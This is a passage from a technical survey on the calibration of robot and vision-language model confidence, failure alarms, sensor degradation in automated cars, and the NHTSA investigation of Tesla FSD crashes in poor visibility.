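Zollo and Zemel also tried two ways to improve calibration. One was a prompt ensemble, in which a language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, the VLA computes a confidence for each version, and the average becomes the final score. The robot still follows the original instruction. For OpenVLA, the ensemble cut the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial tasks, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. For the other three VLAs, which they tested only on the Spatial tasks, it changed the ECE by less than 0.01.

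The other method builds on Platt scaling, which converts a raw confidence c into a corrected one:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αc + β)))

Engineers choose α and β to fit past attempts with known outcomes. For example, with α = 4 and β = −3, a raw confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.65, and 0.6 becomes 0.35. Like temperature scaling, this adjustment normally leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Action-wise Platt scaling fits a separate α and β for each of the seven numbers in a movement and then averages the results. The probabilities for these numbers may need different corrections because, for example, the gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, while a sharp turn of the wrist may be rare. Zollo and Zemel found that the ECE differed by up to a factor of two from one number to another. Correcting them separately reduced the overall ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

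They tested these methods only in simulation, mostly on familiar tasks, and left changes such as different lighting to future work. Both methods may fall short when the view is poor. All 20 versions of the instruction come with the same image, so blur would affect every one of them. A correction fitted on clean images may also fail on degraded ones, as Ferdous found with temperature scaling on dark photographs.

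### Similarity to successful demonstrations

In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a confidence score that also works for flow-matching models. It uses the VLA's internal features, the numbers the model computes while turning its inputs into a movement. The researchers assumed that a robot is more likely to succeed in situations that resemble successful demonstrations.

To measure this resemblance, the method assigns 64 random values of +1 or −1 to each moment in the demonstrations and trains a small network to predict them from the features. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its values exactly. If it occurs 100 times with different values each time, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average of n such values has an expected square of 1/n. The squared prediction should therefore be about 1 for a situation seen once and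 0.01 for one seen 100 times, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar situation.

This reasoning applies only to situations that appear in the demonstrations. If no demonstration contained heavy blur, the output for a blurred image depends on how the network generalises and may not be large.

The network also takes the step number into account, because an open gripper is normal before the robot grasps an object but a bad sign after it has lifted one. Platt scaling then turns the score into a probability of success, using a small set of attempts with known outcomes. For π0.5, Huang and colleagues used 50 of the 500 attempts on each task set for this step and tested on the rest. The results halfway through the task were:

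| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always state the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| DeepSVDD, another measure of familiarity | 0.057 | 0.571 |
| Linear model trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.876 |

VLAConf has the worst ECE of the four, but it is by far the best at separating successful attempts from failed ones. On OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, it also took only 65 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 713 for a prompt ensemble.

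The AUROC of 0.876 may be too favourable, though. Huang and colleagues measured progress in successful attempts up to the moment of success. Failed attempts presumably ran until the time limit, so their halfway point came later. VLAConf uses the step number, so it may have separated the two groups partly by elapsed time.

VLAConf's confidence before the first movement avoids this problem, but it had no advantage over the average success rate. For π0.5, its Brier score was 0.082, slightly worse than the 0.079 that stating the average success rate for each task set would have scored. In 151 attempts with a real robot arm, the average success rate would also have scored better than VLAConf on all three tasks. When the robot folded towels, it succeeded in 24 of 48 attempts, and VLAConf's Brier score was 0.271, worse than the 0.25 that always stating 50% would have scored.

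Huang and colleagues also used the score to decide when π0.5 should get help. In 300 simulated attempts, π0.5 succeeded 88.7% of the time alone. When a more capable control model briefly took over in the 10% of attempts that VLAConf rated riskiest, success rose to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when it helped in a random 9%. They ranked the attempts using recordings of complete runs, which a working robot wouldn't have. When the more capable model helped in 30% of attempts, success rose only to 92.0%, although differences of this size could be due to chance.

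### How success falls as images get worse

The main tests of robots with degraded images measure success and leave out confidence. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, three of which affect the camera image most directly. Their "noise" category includes blur, fog and glass-like distortion. Success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Lighting | Noise |
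|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 |

Moving the camera hurt performance the most, although the image stayed sharp. A person could still see where everything was, so the models probably failed more because they had not learned to handle the new view than because the image lacked information. Checking only for blur or darkness would not detect this problem.

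When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, the success rate fell to nearly zero, but when they blacked out only the main one, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. A model's confidence should therefore depend on what all its cameras show together, and one black image doesn't always justify stopping.

Newer models are more robust. On the final version of the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4% of tasks with a moved camera, 88.7% with changed lighting and 75.8% with noise. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 69.7%, 98.3% and 84.0%.

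LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five levels by how many of four models solved each one, so the levels don't measure severity. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests seven VLAs at three severity levels of each disturbance, with 200 attempts per level. The table gives success rates for three of these VLAs at severity 1 / 2 / 3, in per cent.

| Disturbance | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | TBD-VLA |
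|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 72.5 / 27.0 / 0.0 | 68.0 / 37.0 / 1.5 | 69.0 / 69.5 / 55.5 |
| Motion blur | 65.0 / 34.5 / 0.5 | 56.0 / 26.5 / 2.0 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 |
| 10%, 20% or 40% of image covered | 62.0 / 45.0 / 21.5 | 41.5 / 17.5 / 7.5 | 52.0 / 42.0 / 19.0 |
| Brighter or darker light | 74.0 / 75.0 / 74.5 | 68.5 / 67.0 / 65.0 | 62.5 / 68.0 / 66.5 |
| Sensor noise | 74.0 / 71.5 / 70.0 | 64.5 / 57.5 / 56.0 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 66.0 |

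On undisturbed images, the three models succeeded in 97.0%, 92.5% and 95.5% of attempts. Even the mildest disturbances, including JPEG compression that a person would barely notice, lowered these rates by about 20 percentage points or more. Something besides image quality may therefore have differed between the clean and disturbed runs, so the changes from one severity to the next are more reliable than the initial drop.

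TBD-VLA succeeded in more than half of its attempts under blur that stopped π0.5 completely, so engineers can't set one blur limit that suits every robot. To match its success rate, π0.5's confidence would have to fall from about 0.7 to almost zero in two steps of defocus blur and stay nearly constant as the lighting changes. Chen and colleagues recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, so their results don't show whether confidence changes this way or whether the robots slowed down or hesitated. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) extends this kind of test to outdated camera images.

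### The closest test of confidence on poor images

Huang and colleagues came closest to the missing measurement when they tested VLAConf on LIBERO-Plus. With noisy images, π0.5 succeeded in only 20.7% of attempts. The method's ECE before the first movement was just 0.010, but the team had refitted the Platt scaling on attempts from the changed tasks, so VLAConf's confidence was already adjusted to the low success rate. Its Brier score was 0.164, the same as predicting a 20.7% chance of success every time. OpenVLA-OFT showed the same pattern.

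A robot at work wouldn't get this correction when its lens became dirty. If it had been calibrated on clean images, its confidence might stay far too high. VLAConf's Brier score for π0.5 improved to 0.046 halfway through the task, so the robot's progress may show problems that the first image does not. But the improvement may also reflect elapsed time, as with the clean images.

The test also pools all strengths of noise, so it can't show whether confidence falls as the noise gets stronger. LIBERO-MOR already has images at graded severities. Running VLAConf on them, with its calibration fixed on clean images, would let researchers plot confidence against severity.

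### Alarms that go off during a task

Some systems monitor a robot for signs of failure while it works, but they don't necessarily estimate its probability of success. An alarm could make the robot stop, move to get a better view, or ask a person for help. Some robot planners ask for help under a statistical guarantee.

One approach compares successive plans. Suppose a VLA plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans again. The last five movements of the old plan should roughly match the first five of the new one, and a large difference suggests that the model's confidence is low. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) includes a method like this as one of its baselines. The method could miss a smeared lens, since the smear might push every plan in the same wrong direction.

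Other detectors read the VLA's internal features. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, use them to estimate how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration that lasts T steps, the share remaining at step t is 1 − t/T. They train a simple linear formula to predict this share from the features of π0.5, using only successful demonstrations. During a new attempt, the score is:

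score = estimated share remaining − expected share remaining

The expected share comes from the average length of the successful demonstrations. If that average is 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the formula estimates that 75% remains, the score is 0.35. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold, which Bhardwaj and colleagues set using demonstrations held out from the training data.

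This rule has a built-in delay. If the threshold is 0.2 and the robot gets stuck at step 20, the score rises by 0.01 per step and the alarm goes off just after step 40. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but would interrupt more attempts that are slow but successful. Tasks that vary a lot in length are a particular problem for this method, which is why VLA-FAIL uses a threshold that stays constant throughout the task.

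Bhardwaj and colleagues compare detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that the alarm interrupts one in 20 successful attempts. Even at that rate, a large share of alarms can be false. If a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts and the detector catches 60 of the 100 failures, 45 of the 105 alarms (43%) will be false.

They define warning time as the share of the attempt that has passed when the alarm first goes off, averaged over failed attempts. Their formal definition counts only the failures that the detector catches, so a detector that misses the difficult ones could appear faster than it is. It also matters whether the alarm comes before or after the failure, which *FailureSpot* (2026) checks by comparing the time of each alarm with the moment when the attempt went wrong.

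On six real-world tasks, the progress method had an AUROC of 0.78. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested rival detectors in simulation, on both familiar and new tasks. Two that flag anything unusual did much worse on new tasks, with AUROC falling from 0.88 to 0.67 for the one that monitors images and from 0.90 to 0.63 for the one that monitors internal features. SAFE, a detector that also learns from failed attempts, fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. An unusual image is therefore not a reliable sign of failure. Similarly, making brightness changes more severe barely affected π0.5.

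SAFE computes a risk score from internal features at each step. Its alarm threshold changes during the task, staying above the normal scores for successful attempts at each point. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that such thresholds gave more stable results across two VLAs than fixed ones.

But what is normal can change with the conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the failure detector SAFE on a real robot arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. Performance was measured by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. With the VLA π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while an alarm that went off in every attempt would have scored 0.73. Training and calibrating SAFE on deliberately altered scenes and instructions raised its score to 0.54. With a second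 VLA, π0-FAST, the same training and calibration raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 that a constant alarm would have scored.

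## What happens when a car's cameras and sensors are impaired?

When glare or fog impairs a car's cameras, its software may keep driving as if the view were clear. A second type of sensor can make up for the loss, but only if the software relies less on the impaired one. In laboratory tests, many driving models answer questions about the road almost as well with damaged images as with clean ones, partly because they can guess the answers without using the images. The US safety regulator is investigating nine crashes in which, by its account, Tesla's driver-assistance software warned the driver at the last moment or not at all.

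### How weather affects each sensor

Most automated cars use some combination of cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records the light that reaches it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to measure the distance to whatever they hit. Radar does the same with radio waves, and also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in the echo's frequency.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
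|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Loses all detail in the bright area | Some extra noise | Almost no effect |
| Fog | Loses contrast with distance | Weaker echoes, and false ones from droplets | Little effect |
| Dust | Much like fog, but often sudden | Much like fog | Little effect |
| Rain | Drops on the glass distort the image | Weaker and scattered echoes | Some loss in heavy rain |

Low sun can overload part of a camera's sensor, and that part of the image then turns plain white, regardless of what is there. A shorter exposure brings back some detail but darkens the rest of the image. Lidar is less affected because it supplies its own light and filters out most other wavelengths.

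Fog scatters light, so it affects both cameras and lidar. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so in fog that leaves an object 42% of its contrast, only about 18% of the usual echo returns, assuming it scatters laser light about as strongly as visible light. Lidar can detect very faint echoes, so it isn't necessarily worse than a camera in fog. But the droplets also send back echoes, which can look like an object just in front of the car.

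Car radar typically uses waves about four millimetres long. Fog droplets are only hundredths of a millimetre across, so the waves pass through fog and fine dust almost unchanged. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves, so heavy rain weakens the echo somewhat. Radar's main drawback is its coarse picture. It may detect a large object ahead without showing whether the object is a stopped lorry or a sign above the road.

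A failed reading can look the same as an empty road. If a laser pulse doesn't return, there may be nothing ahead, or dust may have scattered the pulse. A camera image that shows no car is ambiguous in the same way. The software needs each sensor's current range before it treats a lack of detected objects as evidence that the way is clear.

### When one sensor can correct another

Sensor fusion combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate. Suppose a car's radar gives an 80% probability that something is blocking the lane, which is odds of 4 to 1. The camera is facing the sun but gives a 97% probability that the lane is clear, or about 32 to 1. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the sensors' errors are unrelated, the combined odds that the lane is clear are:

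32 / 4 = 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89

If the glare had lowered the camera's confidence that there was no obstacle to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, the combined odds would have been 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 to 1, which means a 73% probability of an obstacle. The radar reading is the same in both cases, but it can correct the camera only when the camera's confidence has fallen.

Most modern systems combine sensor data inside a neural network instead of multiplying final probabilities, but they have a similar weakness. They usually convert camera and lidar data into a shared overhead map of the scene. According to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), this works well in ideal conditions, but performance drops substantially when data from either sensor are missing, corrupted or noisy.

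Some recent designs estimate how much to trust each sensor. *RAF* (2026) estimates the reliability of every pixel in the camera image and suppresses information from unreliable areas. In its published examples, the estimate was high everywhere in a clean image, low everywhere in a fully degraded one, and low only in the affected areas of a partly degraded one. RAF does not yet do this for lidar or radar. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses whether to use the camera, the lidar or both for each object. This should help with glare, which may hide one car but not the next.

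Such designs need at least one sensor that still works. Thick fog can impair cameras and lidar together, which makes their errors related. If both miss a stopped car because of the fog, their agreement will look like confirmation that the road is empty.

### Detection scores under corruption

Researchers usually test a detector in the laboratory by corrupting recordings from real drives and measuring how well it still finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions. One benchmark, nuScenes-C, has 20 types of corruption, including weather, sensor noise and motion blur. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high if a detector finds most objects while reporting few that aren't there.

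The camera and lidar detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) scored 74.9 on clean data and averaged 68.5 on corrupted data, a relative loss of 8.55%. Another detector, RoboFusion, averaged only 63.9 on corrupted data, but its relative loss was almost the same, at 8.58%. MambaFusion's lead on corrupted data therefore comes almost entirely from its higher score on clean data. By the relative measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich applied to image classifiers, it is no more robust to corruption than RoboFusion.

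The result also depends on which sensors a test corrupts. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) applies eight corruptions at three severities, but it corrupts either all six camera images or the lidar, never both together. This simulates glare fairly well but overstates how well fusion works in fog. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also tests both sensors together, applying snow, fog or motion blur to each at the same severity. It notes that existing methods simulate corruption of only one sensor at a time, although severe weather can affect both.

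These mAP scores don't measure whether a detector's confidence is right, because mAP uses confidence only to rank detections. If fog halved every confidence value, the ranking and the score would stay the same. But a car that brakes only for objects detected with at least 50% confidence would no longer brake for many real ones.

This example also shows that lower confidence does not always make an agent more cautious. A drop in a VLM's confidence in its answer gives an agent a reason to stop or ask, but a car may act as if nobody were there when its detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present falls. The car therefore needs a separate estimate of whether it would have detected a pedestrian in the current conditions.

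*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to measuring confidence. It merges the output of seven detectors on clean and corrupted versions of the same scene. It then matches detections between the two versions and records how much their confidence and position change, along with any missing or extra objects. But it counts a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 the same as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9. The result shows how sensitive the detectors are to corruption, but not whether their confidence followed their accuracy.

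### Driving questions with the image blacked out

Researchers also want to use VLMs in cars, to explain driving decisions in words and sometimes to make them. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 VLMs with a benchmark called DriveBench. It has 20,498 question-answer pairs about what surrounding objects are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do and how the car is moving. The tests used clean images, 15 types of corrupted images (such as those affected by darkness, fog, water on the lens or failed cameras) and completely black images.

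Another language model graded the answers and their explanations. On questions about surrounding objects, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 35.4 with clean images, 35.3 with corrupted ones and 36.5 with black ones. Xie and colleagues also had people answer a sample of the multiple-choice questions. These people's grades fell by about a fifth when the images were corrupted, from 47.7 to 38.3 on surrounding objects and from 69.5 to 54.1 on the car's own movement, so the corruptions removed information that people relied on. Their grades are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's, because the grading rewarded explanations and the people gave none.

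Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is easier to interpret. The table shows the percentage of questions about surrounding objects that were answered correctly. Guessing would get about 33% right, and people got 93.3% right with clean images.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
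| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Three of these models did about as well without any visual input. The questions state which camera shows an object and where it is in the image, and Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B could use these clues to guess how the object was moving. Before they rebalanced the source data, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement. A model that guesses in these ways can appear robust, as in the earlier missing-image tests.

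The models that lost the most accuracy may have behaved better than the table suggests. They scored 23.5% and 17.5%, which is below chance, so they may have declined to answer some questions. They may instead have favoured an option that was usually wrong, and the accuracy score can't distinguish the two.

When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points in fog and 13 in darkness, and some models replied that they couldn't determine the answer from such an image. The researchers conclude that the models have some awareness of corruption but rarely act on it unless prompted. But the prompt had already told the models what was wrong, so this result doesn't show that they could have noticed it themselves.

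In a separate test, the larger LLaVA-1.5 model could often recognise how an image was corrupted, but this had no visible effect on its other answers. It named the type of corruption correctly 61.6% of the time for weather and 79.8% for motion blur. When asked about the car's surroundings, it answered "going ahead" under every type of corruption, and mentioning the corruption hardly changed its accuracy.

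### Newer tests of driving models

The models in DriveBench date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four frontier models steer a real Toyota Corolla at low speed around a course of cones in a car park. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. The other three, including Claude Fable 5.1, never got past halfway. The car could keep moving while a model was thinking, so the models also had to cope with an outdated view. The test shows how far these models have come, but it measured driving ability, not how their confidence changes when the camera is impaired.

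DriveBench did not record confidence, but the more recent *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) did. It compared general-purpose and driving-specific VLMs on clean and corrupted images. Accuracy and the reliability of confidence didn't always change together, so an engineer who improves one still has to check the other. No model did consistently well on accuracy, calibration and AUROC. Adding a method that runs while the model answers raised accuracy for some combinations of model and dataset, and many of these gains remained under corruption, but they did not always come with more reliable confidence.

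Other successors score models differently. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts a correct answer as a failure if the images did not justify answering. GPT-4o's 59.5% on black images would earn no credit under that rule. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests the path a model plans for the car and includes collisions in its scores. VLM-based systems were more robust than other driving models under most sensor corruptions, but the paper calls their robustness inadequate.

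### Tesla's alert for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies entirely on cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, when Tesla began phasing out radar, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. The warning covers the whole view, so the system could in principle provide the separate estimate that an object detector lacks.

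The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, lists glare and airborne matter that reduces visibility among the conditions that impaired the cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's replies revealed additional similar crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

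If NHTSA's account is right, this was cliff-edge degradation. A driver who assumed the cameras could see because there was no alert would have learned otherwise too late to react.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak claim, since an affected crash could still have happened. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also believed there may have been more such crashes, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented a consistent search for them.

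On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last investigative step. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. That figure includes all vehicles of the covered models with FSD, whether or not anyone has found a fault in them. The document also adds six more recent incidents for review and raises concerns about both the original detection system and the updated one.

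The alleged defect has not been established. The nine crashes can't show how often the system fails, because the published documents don't include how many times it warned drivers early enough. But the crashes raise a reasonable concern about the design, since glare and fog are ordinary conditions.

### What the regulator asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), many of them about the balance between missed and false alarms. NHTSA asked which confidence threshold triggers each alert and whether the driver can swipe the alert away. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction, how soon the alert follows, and how much later FSD hands over control. A sensible threshold would be of little use if these steps took too long.

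In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied how the change affects drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. If most alerts were false or concerned mild haze, a quieter alert might stop drivers from learning to ignore them. But without the chime, drivers can't notice the alert while looking away from the screen. Tesla could have kept the chime for severe cases only, but it hasn't explained in its public documents whether it considered this.

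NHTSA also asks about two programs, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it requests the threshold and the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct non-alarms. It also requests the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust in each program's training and test data. NHTSA asks about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unneeded braking in poor visibility. Tesla has to report any trade-offs, such as more missed detections.

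Tesla has been much more positive in public. In April 2025 it said it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the degradation glare causes. In its request, NHTSA also quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether these statements are accurate. Using data straight from the camera sensor might recover detail that ordinary image processing discards in bright light, but it can't recover light that fog or dust has kept from reaching the camera.

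NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the contents are not public, so they can't yet count as evidence either way.

Tesla's replies may not become public either. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about alert thresholds and unneeded braking. The answers about the chime and the alarm counts were still due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire reply during the first phase, and NHTSA published no version of it. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment*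 (2026) sought similar protection for data on eight incidents. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no recall, no closing document and no public reply to the July questions.

### Braking when nothing is there

A car can also make the opposite mistake and react too readily. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after drivers reported "phantom braking", sudden slowing with nothing ahead. It closed the case without action in a document dated 29 June 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 July, the same day as the questions about missed visibility alerts.

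The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. At motorway speeds, cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds. They stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions. Reports to the agency became rare after Tesla updated its software in early 2022, falling to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard when it closed the case, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

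Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but the documents don't establish that removing radar caused both the phantom braking and the visibility crashes. Many drivers reported phantom braking in sunshine with shadows on the road, where the cameras had a clear view but the software apparently misread the scene. The visibility crashes involve a different failure, and perhaps a different program. The documents also don't establish that Tesla reduced phantom braking by accepting more missed hazards, though the answer to NHTSA's question about unneeded braking in poor visibility could show whether it did.

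Unneeded braking isn't necessarily harmless just because it caused no collisions. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a Model 3 was stopped on an Arizona freeway with its driver assistance engaged when another vehicle hit it from behind. Nothing published so far links that stop to a false alarm, but the crash shows why stopping in a traffic lane isn't automatically the safe choice, even for a car that can't see.

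### Moving the alarm threshold

Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program scores each minute of driving by how impaired the cameras seem, and the alarm sounds when the score is above the threshold. The scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 in clear minutes and mean 2 in impaired minutes, both with standard deviation 1. Out of 10,000 minutes, 100 are impaired.

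| Threshold | Missed alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 3 | 84 | 13 | 54% |

The best of these thresholds depends on how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one. If it is five times as bad, a threshold of 3 gives the lowest total penalty. If it is 20 times as bad, the best threshold is 2, with a penalty of 50 × 20 + 225 = 1,225. If it is 100 times as bad, the best threshold is 1.

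That last result assumes that drivers respond to every alarm. At a threshold of 1, about 19 out of 20 alarms are false, mostly because clear minutes are much more common. Drivers who start ignoring alarms will also miss the correct ones, so the lowest threshold may prevent fewer crashes than the table implies. An engineer could use a low threshold for a mild notice and a higher one for a chime.

Moving the threshold doesn't make the program better at recognising impaired cameras. Its AUROC for telling impaired minutes from clear ones is 0.92 at any threshold. Better training data, or a radar that detects objects the cameras miss, could improve this. If either raised the mean score in impaired minutes from 2 to 3, missed alarms at a threshold of 2 would fall from 50 to 16, while false alarms would stay at 225.

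The threshold also affects when an alarm sounds. If a car drives into a dust cloud and its score rises steadily from 0 to 2 over ten seconds, a threshold of 1 triggers the alarm after five seconds and a threshold of 2 triggers it after ten. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 139 metres in the five seconds between them. Both alarms would count as correct in a simple tally, even if the later one sounded just before a crash. NHTSA therefore also asked Tesla how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash.

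## Why does confidence stay high when perception fails?

Confidence can stay high because of how a network turns scores into probabilities, how engineers train and correct it, what a model has learned from text, or how one component passes its results to the next. Researchers have tested some of these causes in experiments, while others fit the evidence but are only plausible. Most of the experiments used image classifiers or VLMs, not complete agents.

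### How scores can grow away from the training data

An image classifier computes a score for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two answers, the result depends only on the gap between their scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Suppose a network tells empty crossings from occupied ones by a single feature, h, a number it computes from the image. Its score for "empty" exceeds its score for "occupied" by 3h. Typical training images of empty crossings have h = 1, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If glare raises h to 3, confidence rises to 0.9999 because the gap between the scores keeps growing in proportion to h. No training image had such a high h, so nothing the network learned justifies the extra confidence.

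Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes highly confident when almost any input is scaled up far enough. ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change linearly. As every pixel value is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the input moves in a straight line. It can't leave a region and later return, because the regions have no dents or holes, so it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the fastest-rising score pulls away from the others and confidence approaches 100%. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two scores change in exactly the same way within a region. Temperature scaling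 can't prevent the effect, because it divides the scores by a constant and the gap between them still grows without limit.

Pixel values in real images have a limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a camera. To check how much of the effect remains, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the values back into the valid range. Ordinary networks trained on four image collections were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. With the typical multiplier for one of these collections, CIFAR-10, about 88% of the values would end up at their maximum, making the image more like a badly overexposed frame than a foggy one.

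The effect was weaker on other unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on noise. Its confidence fell, but 0.10 would have been appropriate because none of the ten classes could be right.

### Why confidence sometimes falls instead

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found an opposite tendency, in which predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. The pattern appeared in eight datasets of images and text, with several network designs and three training objectives.

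In the crossing example, this happens if damage pushes h towards 0. Confidence is 0.65 at h = 0.2 and 0.5 at h = 0. Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers of their networks, which respond strongly to a small set of patterns that the training images share. Unfamiliar images match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's biases, which are fixed numbers, largely determine the output. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found the same shrinkage when a network trained on CIFAR-10 processed images of house numbers. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) reports that corrupting images lowered classifiers' confidence overall.

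Both findings can be true because they concern different inputs. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly studied images with normal pixel values and unfamiliar content. In both cases, confidence depends on whether the damage makes the network's features larger or smaller. According to *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024), large features can produce 99% confidence even when they match the chosen class poorly, whereas small features have to match it closely to do the same. Shekhar and Rahnev's striped patterns, which raised confidence without raising accuracy, seem to have made the features larger.

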